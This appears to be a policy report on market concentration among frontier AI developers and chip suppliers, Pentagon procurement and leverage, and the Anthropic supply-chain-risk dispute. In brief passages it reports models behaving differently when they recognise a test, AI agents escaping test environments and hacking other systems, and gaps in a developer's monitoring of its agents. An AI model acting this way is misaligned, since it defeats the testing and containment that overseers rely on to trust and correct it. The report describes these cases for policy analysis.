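The deal did not reduce the number of frontier developers or raise the HHI, because SpaceX had not been a frontier developer. It may still affect the Pentagon's bargaining position. The same company now launches the Pentagon's satellites and supplies one of the three models on its unclassified platform, so a dispute over one could spread to the other. During a public quarrel with Musk in 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Northrop Grumman's purchase of a rocket-motor maker suggests that a merger between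 companies that are not direct rivals can weaken the Pentagon's position.

Companies can also combine staff and technology without a conventional merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer of large models, and paid to license its technology. Inflection survived as a company but stopped competing at the frontier. Lawyers call this kind of deal an acquihire. It can escape the usual merger review because nobody buys the company. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) reports that the FTC has begun to pay attention to these deals.

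The FTC also studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Ferguson was wary of rushing to regulate AI, though the law firm White & Case, in *Eyes on AI*, expects antitrust enforcement in the industry to continue under Trump. From Broadband Breakfast's report, his main worry about mergers seems to be that companies will buy up rivals and create a monopoly "somewhere in the supply chain". He also does not want existing monopolies in inputs such as chips and energy to squeeze AI developers.

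White House officials have been more relaxed about concentration. In August 2025 Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on competition (Axios, 2025). In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, told antitrust officials to be wary of intervening in AI. He said that concentration did not seem to be a problem and that the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026).

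A market with five developers is more concentrated than Baasch suggested. Even if they were all the same size, the HHI would be 0.20, above the 0.18 threshold for a highly concentrated market. A merger of any two would raise it to 0.28. Under the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a rise of more than 0.01 in such a market is enough to presume harm. Baasch's better argument was that the developers keep overtaking one another, which the HHI does not measure. That supports leaving five competing companies alone, but it would not justify letting two of them merge.

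The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote in May that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Aspin and Perry made nearly the same promise while urging defence companies to merge, so a government can let the market choose which companies survive and still influence how many do.

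### Whether safety rules would protect the largest developers

Safety rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for one with $500 million, perhaps enough to keep the smaller company out of the market. Ferguson had this sort of barrier in mind when he said that the companies wanted to "insulate their incumbency from challenge".

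Critics made the same accusation in June, when Amodei proposed mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted renewed claims that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such limits, according to Fortune (2026).

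Supporters usually reply that such rules can exempt small developers. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly called for fewer hurdles for young companies that do not work at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI supports, would require audits only of the top developers. With a threshold like this, the developer with $500 million in revenue would pay nothing and gain a small advantage over its larger competitors.

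An exemption stops helping a company once it is large enough to challenge the leaders, but by then the cost of compliance, including audits, is minor compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Anthropic's computing bill was $9.9 billion in a single quarter, while compliance costs $50 million a year.

Delay could matter more than the direct cost. According to the OECD, a leading model typically stays in the lead for only a few months, so a two-month wait for approval could use up much of the time in which it earns the most. If the tests took equally long for everyone, the leaders would suffer too, but a newcomer with a single product would find the wait harder to survive than Google, which has other income.

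A size threshold does not fully answer Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. If the leading developers design the tests, they may choose methods that suit their own models. Banks and hospitals might then expect the same certificate from every supplier, including those the law exempts. Cohere competes for such customers, so Gomez has a commercial reason to object, but his concern is reasonable. An independent body could reduce the problem by writing the tests and consulting smaller developers.

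The defence industry offers some evidence for both sides, since exemptions for newcomers are possible but can come very late. Congress exempted most newcomers from the Pentagon's accounting rules in 2025, more than twenty years after Rumsfeld complained that procurement rules were driving businesses away. For AI, the question is still largely hypothetical. In September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, expected it to be difficult to pass any AI safety law soon.

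### How the levers compare with those of 1993

| Lever | Defence, 1993 to 1997 | AI, 2025 and 2026 | Direction for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's stated plans | The Pentagon expected to keep one or two makers of most equipment | The Pentagon wants several suppliers | Against concentration |
| Public money | Repayment of part of the restructuring costs after mergers | Contracts with several developers, small beside their revenue | Slightly against concentration |
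| Merger review | The Pentagon gained a stronger voice and let the large mergers through | No merger between leading developers yet; a White House official urges restraint | Untested |
| Exemption from antitrust law | Advisers rejected one for mergers | Companies want one for safety coordination; a Senate bill would grant it, but officials are sceptical | Unclear |
| Regulation | Procurement rules deterred outsiders | Proposed safety rules would mostly cover the largest developers | Probably small |
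| Exclusion of a supplier | Not part of the policy | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic | Towards fewer suppliers for the Pentagon |

The government is not encouraging AI developers to merge, and the Pentagon, its main buyer of military AI, is trying to avoid depending on a single developer. The AI companies themselves are seeking the antitrust exemption, much as defence contractors pressed Perry to repay their merger costs. Unlike the contractors, who won repayment quietly, the AI companies made their request in public and met immediate opposition.

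Merger review is the most likely way for the government to return to its 1993 policy of encouraging consolidation. If a leading developer ran out of money, officials might let a competitor buy it to save its models and staff. That could leave the Pentagon with two suppliers of proprietary models for its classified networks instead of three.

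## Concentration among accelerator suppliers

The leading AI developers all depend on a few companies for their accelerators. Those companies sell mostly to private customers, and several of the most important are in Asia, outside direct American control.

### How companies make an accelerator

Accelerator designers such as Nvidia usually own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, which etches the circuits onto discs of silicon. A packaging plant then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of very fast memory, so that the processor spends less time idle while data arrives. Other companies make the memory.

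Nvidia dominates accelerator design. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, and its operating profit was 67% of revenue. This is far more than the profit of almost 32% on the Patriot that Raytheon's employees hid from the Army. Nvidia can earn it openly because it sells a commercial product and does not have to justify its prices.

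Chip design is almost certainly highly concentrated, although Nvidia's exact market share is hard to calculate because Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent out time on them rather than sell them. The HHI can't be lower than the square of the largest company's share, so any share above 42% puts a market over the 0.18 threshold for high concentration. Nvidia's share would be below 42% only if its rivals' chips were worth more than $146 billion a quarter, a third more than Nvidia's own data-centre sales. The comparison is rough because those sales include networking equipment, but AMD, which sells the closest substitute, is far smaller than Nvidia.

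Fabrication is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the main accelerators of Nvidia, AMD and Google. Only Samsung and Intel have plants that come close to its most advanced ones. If TSMC made nine tenths of all accelerators and Samsung made the rest, the HHI would be 0.82. TSMC also does much of the packaging, although specialist packaging companies offer some alternative. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory, so the HHI of the memory market is at least about 0.33, whatever their shares.

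Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on TSMC to make their chips, so the number of designers overstates the number of independent suppliers. A customer unhappy with Nvidia can turn to AMD or Google, but if TSMC's plants stopped, all three would run out of new chips at about the same time. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Nvidia also reserves its suppliers' capacity well in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's stock market filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's production costs are about $117 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate, so these commitments could cover more than three years of production if most are for manufacturing. Firm orders make suppliers more willing to build new plants,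 but they may leave less capacity for smaller designers to buy.

### Who buys accelerators

The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or 56%. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses, whose purchases had nearly tripled in a year.

Governments are minor customers for accelerator suppliers. At the rate of its last quarter, Nvidia would take in $463 billion a year, more than the Pentagon awarded in all its contracts in fiscal year 2020. Even if the Pentagon spent its whole $13.4 billion request for AI and autonomous systems on Nvidia's products, it would provide less than 3% of that revenue. Governments therefore lack the buyer power that may have held weapons prices down after the defence mergers.

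Large cloud companies have a way to push back that governments lack, which is to design their own chips. If designing a chip costs D, buying an accelerator costs p and having one's own chip made costs c, the design pays for itself after N chips:

$$N = \frac{D}{p - c}$$

Suppose it costs $2 billion to design an accelerator and $15,000 to make each one, while a comparable Nvidia chip costs $40,000. A buyer that designs its own would break even at 80,000 chips. A cloud company that needs 500,000 would save $10.5 billion, but a government that needs 5,000 would spend $400,000 per chip on the design alone.

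Real savings are smaller, because a company's own chip may be slower and its engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips. But Google's chips are good enough that Anthropic, which competes with Google, uses them.

So far the threat has cost Nvidia little profit. Its gross margin was 73.4% a year ago and 75.0% in the previous quarter. It expects 71% to 72% in the next quarter, which may reflect pressure from customers or just the cost of starting production of a new generation of chips. Customers also have little bargaining power when they can't get enough accelerators from anyone.

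Nvidia has also helped smaller cloud companies finance their purchases of its chips, which could expose it to an antitrust suit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). These companies seldom design chips, so their growth makes Nvidia less dependent on customers that do. In-house design gives customers more designers to choose from but not another foundry, because TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

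### The Trusted Foundry and the sale of IBM's plants

The Pentagon has already depended on a chip maker that did not need its business. In 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency started the Trusted Foundry programme, under which IBM made advanced chips for the whole government on a sole-source contract. Chip making was moving to Asia, and officials feared that an adversary could tamper with chips made there or steal secret designs. According to GAO's testimony to Congress, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), IBM was the only US-based company that could meet their needs.

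The Defense Science Board warned in February 2005 that the Pentagon had no overall plan for its chip supply and dealt with problems only as they arose, and it urged immediate action. The Pentagon began approving more suppliers in 2006, and by August 2014 it had approved 63 besides IBM. But only 15 of them could fabricate chips, and none offered technology as advanced as IBM's, so contractors made little use of them. As with the 51 contractors of the 1990s, the number of suppliers was a poor measure of the choice a buyer had for a particular product.

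In the defence act for fiscal year 2009, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for its chip supply. The strategy dealt with tampering and leaks, but not with the possibility of the only supplier leaving the business.

IBM announced in October 2014 that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, and pay it $1.5 billion to take them. The Pentagon's orders had evidently not made the business worth keeping. The government committee that reviews foreign investment approved the deal, as members of a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee noted at a 2015 hearing, and the companies completed it that July. Blocking the deal would have kept the plants under American ownership, but IBM was willing to pay to get rid of them.

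GAO considered other approved suppliers, other American-owned foundries and foundries abroad, but found nothing that could replace IBM's plants in the near term. A government-owned plant, or new methods of checking chips made elsewhere, might help later but also had risks. GAO did not publish a cost estimate because the Pentagon treated the details as sensitive, but Mak warned that programmes using these chips could face significant expense and delay.

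GlobalFoundries kept the plants running, so the Pentagon still had a supply of chips, but it lost access to newer technology. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the Pentagon's one trusted source of advanced chips could make circuits no finer than 32 nanometres. The best commercial plants had by then reached 10. Officials hoped that by 2019 they would have methods for using any foundry safely. In August 2018, GlobalFoundries gave up developing its next generation of chips. Two months later, and thirteen years after the first warning, *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 2018) warned that the Pentagon was at "very high risk" of losing this supplier as well and had no plan for replacing it.

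The relationship survived, and in 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, with a first award of $17.3 million, according to Shen's *GF secures US$3.1 billion, 10-year contract from US government*. The contract averages at most $310 million a year. Mak had estimated that an advanced plant would cost several billion dollars to build and possibly several billion more a year to run. Even with much better planning, the Pentagon could not have kept such a plant in business with its own orders alone.

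Mak linked this dependence to the consolidation of the prime contractors, which had made single suppliers of components more common. For advanced chips, though, the rising cost of plants is a better explanation, because it drove companies out of the business worldwide, including in countries whose governments had never encouraged defence mergers.

### The government's stake in Intel

The US government's current plan for secure chips relies heavily on Intel and includes a safeguard against another sale like IBM's. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake, using $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded but not yet paid out. Of this, $5.7 billion came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip plants, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon.

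The safeguard is a five-year option for the government to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the government's shares at about $24 billion in early November, or $55 each. At that price, if Intel sold the foundry, the government could buy 5% of the company for less than half its market value, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

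In the 1990s the Pentagon expected to repay merged defence companies $856 million in restructuring costs. In chip making, the US government has committed ten times as much to help keep a third advanced manufacturer independent. If this support works, fabrication will be less concentrated than it would otherwise have been, but the support hasn't yet given AI developers a real alternative to TSMC.

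The government gave up a good deal of control in return. It has no seat on Intel's board and, with limited exceptions, must vote as the board recommends. It has no special right to information either, so it learns no more about Intel's costs or customers than any other shareholder unless it uses separate powers. It also dropped its right to reclaim, or share profits from, $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid.

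Intel's directors had little time to consider the offer. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), which describes court documents first reported by WIRED, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration's support, including with customers. A shareholder is suing over what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A court will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

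The remark about customers matters for competition because the government regulates Intel's competitors and potential customers while holding an Intel stake that was worth about $61 billion in June. Official pressure on chip designers could bring Intel the orders it needs to become a serious second source, but it could also protect Intel from having to match TSMC's quality.

The CHIPS Act also provided grants to TSMC, Samsung and Micron for plants in the United States. The new plants spread production geographically without adding a supplier. TSMC's plant in Arizona would be valuable if a war stopped production in Taiwan, but of little use in a dispute with TSMC.

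### Export licences and payments to the government

The United States requires licences to sell advanced accelerators to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip in exchange for 25%. There may now be little revenue to share. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter assumes no sales of accelerators to Chinese data centres.

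Export controls reserve much of the Chinese market for Chinese designers such as Huawei, so they may increase the number of independent designers worldwide. But they add little choice for buyers in the United States, where the government treats Huawei as a security threat. The payments create a conflict of interest, because officials who are supposed to refuse dangerous sales would bring in more money by approving them.

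### Antitrust inquiries into Nvidia

The US government last stopped Nvidia from buying a large company in 2022. The FTC had sued to block the purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, and Nvidia abandoned the deal that February. Lockheed Martin dropped its bid for Aerojet Rocketdyne the same month, after a similar objection.

Several inquiries are now open. The table draws on four news reports. Three are from The Next Web: *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), and *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fourth is The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*.

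| Subject | Authority | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales methods, deals and stakes in other companies | US Justice Department | Open since the Biden administration |
| $20 billion licence from the chip designer Groq | US Justice Department | Reported in September 2026 to be examining whether the deal avoided merger review |
| $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face | US Justice Department | Asking questions; Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 |
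| Nvidia's conduct | French competition authority | Almost complete in July 2026 |
| Compliance with conditions on the 2020 purchase of Mellanox | Chinese market regulator | Preliminary finding of violations in September 2025; no final decision |

The Groq deal may matter most for its effect on the number of chip designers. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company, much as Microsoft had done with Inflection. Groq was small, so even a full merger would barely have raised the HHI. But, as with weapons makers, a small designer with a new kind of chip may be a more serious future rival than one would expect from its sales.

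Hugging Face is a site where developers share open models and data. Officials want to know whether owning it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Reuters, quoted by Stan) and use it against competitors. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open. Nvidia is also discussing taking over Reflection or investing more in it. Reflection is one of the eight companies the Pentagon approved for classified networks in May. Nvidia is another, so a takeover would leave seven independent suppliers.

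The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai without conditions in 2024, so the French case is the more serious one for Nvidia. Competition officials from the G7 countries discussed the main inputs for AI at a summit in Paris on 4 December 2026, which was announced in the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

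China's case against Nvidia shows that two governments can place conflicting requirements on one supplier, a difficulty the Pentagon did not have with its prime contractors. When China approved the Mellanox deal, which gave Nvidia the technology to make thousands of processors work together, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms. American export controls later required Nvidia to sell those customers weaker products. Nvidia says China's preliminary finding against it concerns its compliance with those controls. Two of the seven conditions China placed on the deal are secret. On 2 December John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, said Nvidia had also agreed not to move certain critical technology to the United States. He did not say what the technology was or whether the promise still applies.

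None of these inquiries has yet made the market less concentrated. Blocking the Hugging Face deal could keep Nvidia from extending its position into distribution, but it would not create another chip designer or foundry.

### What a government can check through chip makers

Having few suppliers can make oversight easier, because almost every advanced accelerator passes through a small number of plants. An inspector could compare the plants' records with the designers' reported sales. If TSMC's records show a million good processors for one design, packaging losses account for 50,000 and the designer reports 930,000 sales, the designer should have 20,000 in stock or explain where they went. This check would be much harder with fifty foundries.

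Those records become less useful after the first sale. Server makers and cloud companies often resell accelerators or rent them out, so Nvidia may know its customer but not who ends up using the chips. The current dispute over Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, concerns this part of the chain. Commerce Department investigators began examining in 2024 whether the company was routing Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which relies largely on press reports citing unnamed officials. No charges have been made public.

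Chip makers could help to check locations as well. A designer can build a secret key into each accelerator, which the chip uses to sign its replies to a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time t between question and reply sets a maximum distance:

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within 1,500 kilometres of it, since the signal has to travel both ways. That rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. The method also can't show who is using the chip, and a customer in China could rent it over the internet. It depends on the designer to install and protect the keys, which is much easier to arrange with three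 designers than with thirty.

The government has less access to these companies' financial records than to Lockheed Martin's. It buys few accelerators, and they are commercial products, so it can't use the rules on certified cost data to see what they cost to make. It has to rely on export law, antitrust investigations and conditions attached to subsidies, and it did not ask for information rights when it bought its stake in Intel. Export licences can require records of buyers and intended uses, but generally don't cover sales within the United States. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are foreign companies. American rules apply to many of their products because the companies use American tools and software, but inspections at their plants abroad would depend on cooperation from Taiwan or South Korea.

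A supplier can also influence the government. Public Trust Tracker describes a report that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025, citing permission from a senior Commerce official, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department at the Justice Department's request. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and both events may have been proper. But officials investigating a company this important know how much the country depends on it. In November 2026, Nvidia's board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government about reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia's shares rose 30%, according to *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026).

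If Nvidia refused to hand over records, the government could fine it or withhold export licences. Excluding the company from federal contracts would cost it little and could deprive government laboratories of equipment they need. The Air Force was able to suspend Boeing's launch businesses in 2003 because Lockheed Martin had a suitable rocket. AMD and Google could supply substitutes for some of Nvidia's chips, but only as fast as TSMC could make them, and users would have to adapt their software.

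A failure at TSMC would be worse, although not immediately. Accelerators already in data centres would keep working for years, so existing AI services could continue after the supply of new chips stopped. Governments would have some time to respond, but a new advanced plant takes years to build, and IBM's successor never caught up with the leading foundries.

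## What a government can inspect at an AI developer and what it can do when refused

Pentagon auditors check the price of a missile against the supplier's records of hours, materials and quotes, which contain most of what they need. An official overseeing an AI developer has to judge how a model behaves, how well the company protects it, and whether the company's internal practices match its public promises. Much of this information is not recorded, and the developer may not know it either.

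A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can yet read off from them how it will respond to every request. Officials have to find out by testing. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests all miss the mistake is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Testers need about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that happens once in 100,000 uses. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had adopted GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). If each of them made one request a day, the mistake would happen about 13 times a day. Testers can improve their odds by focusing on situations where they expect mistakes, but some models behave differently when they recognise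 a test.

Testing a model reveals little about the developer's security or conduct. To judge whether a spy could copy the weights, an inspector has to know who can access the computers that store them. Checking whether the developer follows its own safety rules requires internal messages, activity logs and conversations with staff. The inspector can get this evidence only if the developer agrees or the law requires the developer to provide it.

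### Which access depends on consent

| Route | What an official can obtain | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Whatever the two sides agree, such as a copy to test before use | The government can buy elsewhere |
| Voluntary testing by US and UK institutes | Access to models, often before release | No legal penalty |
| California's law of 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports, summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
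| EU AI Act | Documents, and access to a model for testing | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sales in the EU |

A government can make inspection a condition of buying a model, but the developer has to agree. The Pentagon's power to demand certified cost data does not help it inspect how a model behaves, because those data show only what a product costs.

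The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Developers benefit because government experts know things about weapons that no company can look up. But neither body can compel a developer to take part, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could limit the access it gave.

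California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and to send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These duties are mandatory, but California's officials mostly receive the company's own account and have no right under the law to test a model.

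Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for technical access, including to source code. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, about three times what Anthropic expected to sell to the US public sector in a year. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

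The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such testing because of the Act's research exemption. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it offers little help in checking the versions that armed forces use.

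Much of what outsiders know about developers' internal conduct still comes from access the companies chose to give. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluation group METR deep access, and in October 2026 METR reported gaps in how the company monitored its own AI agents.

That same month OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of doing so. The researchers also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the dismissals "were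 not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI ran the investigation itself, so outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right. Either way, the case shows a weakness of access by consent, because a company that invites an evaluator in still decides what its employees may tell that evaluator. California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, but it does not give the same protection to employees who talk to a private evaluator.

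### Anthropic's two restrictions

The best evidence of what happens when an AI developer refuses the US government comes from a dispute with Anthropic over how the government could use a model. Anthropic did not refuse an inspection, so the dispute is better evidence of the government's leverage than of its powers to inspect.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon accessed Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic was also one of the four developers that won Pentagon awards in July 2025.

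By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

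In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted on the right to "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated, and that a limit to lawful uses was therefore too weak.

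The Pentagon believed that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

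Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of its restrictions. The Pentagon had reason to object, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But Anthropic was offering to allow exceptions, and the judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operations beyond its terms of use.

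Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private production, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

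Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He signed the formal decision on 3 March.

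Anthropic's exclusion went much further than ordinary debarment, which is temporary and gives a company the chance to respond. It was permanent and took effect at once, and the company had 30 days to appeal afterwards.

The government's lawyers later described a narrower ban to the court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, they said defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Contractors could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. If the government had taken this position from the start, far fewer of Anthropic's customers would have had reason to worry.

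### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Congress passed one in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or "subvert" them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, uses the looser word "manipulate".

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims under the 2010 law and the Constitution, though not on some claims against individual agencies. The official case for the designation was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter it in the middle of an operation. By the time of the ruling the government had backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic,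 partly because of how the company had criticised it in the press.

The Pentagon's own conduct had also undermined the memorandum. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair procedure. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose a different supplier.

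The federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that hears challenges under the 2018 law, was more deferential to the government. In April it had refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances and did not want judges to manage the military's access to AI during a war. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

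On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It held that a supplier's conduct can make it a risk, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

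CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its objection is unsurprising, but Henderson made much the same point. If a supplier becomes a risk by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable, almost any licence that limits use could justify an exclusion.

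Both rulings stand for now. Lin's decision was still in effect when the appeals court ruled, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out under the 2018 law. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they make it risky to treat the September decision as final.

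### Why compulsion might disappoint

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former engineer at a frontier AI developer, writing as jhallard, works through what might have happened if Hegseth had.

In this thought experiment, the government obtains Anthropic's current model without the restrictions. Within about three months, competitors have better ones. The government then obtains the next model, which refuses some military requests because of how Anthropic trained it. No contract clause can change that, so the government compels the company to retrain the model. The work takes twice as long as usual, a few senior researchers resign, investors and customers start to worry about political interference, and the company that officials now control falls behind.

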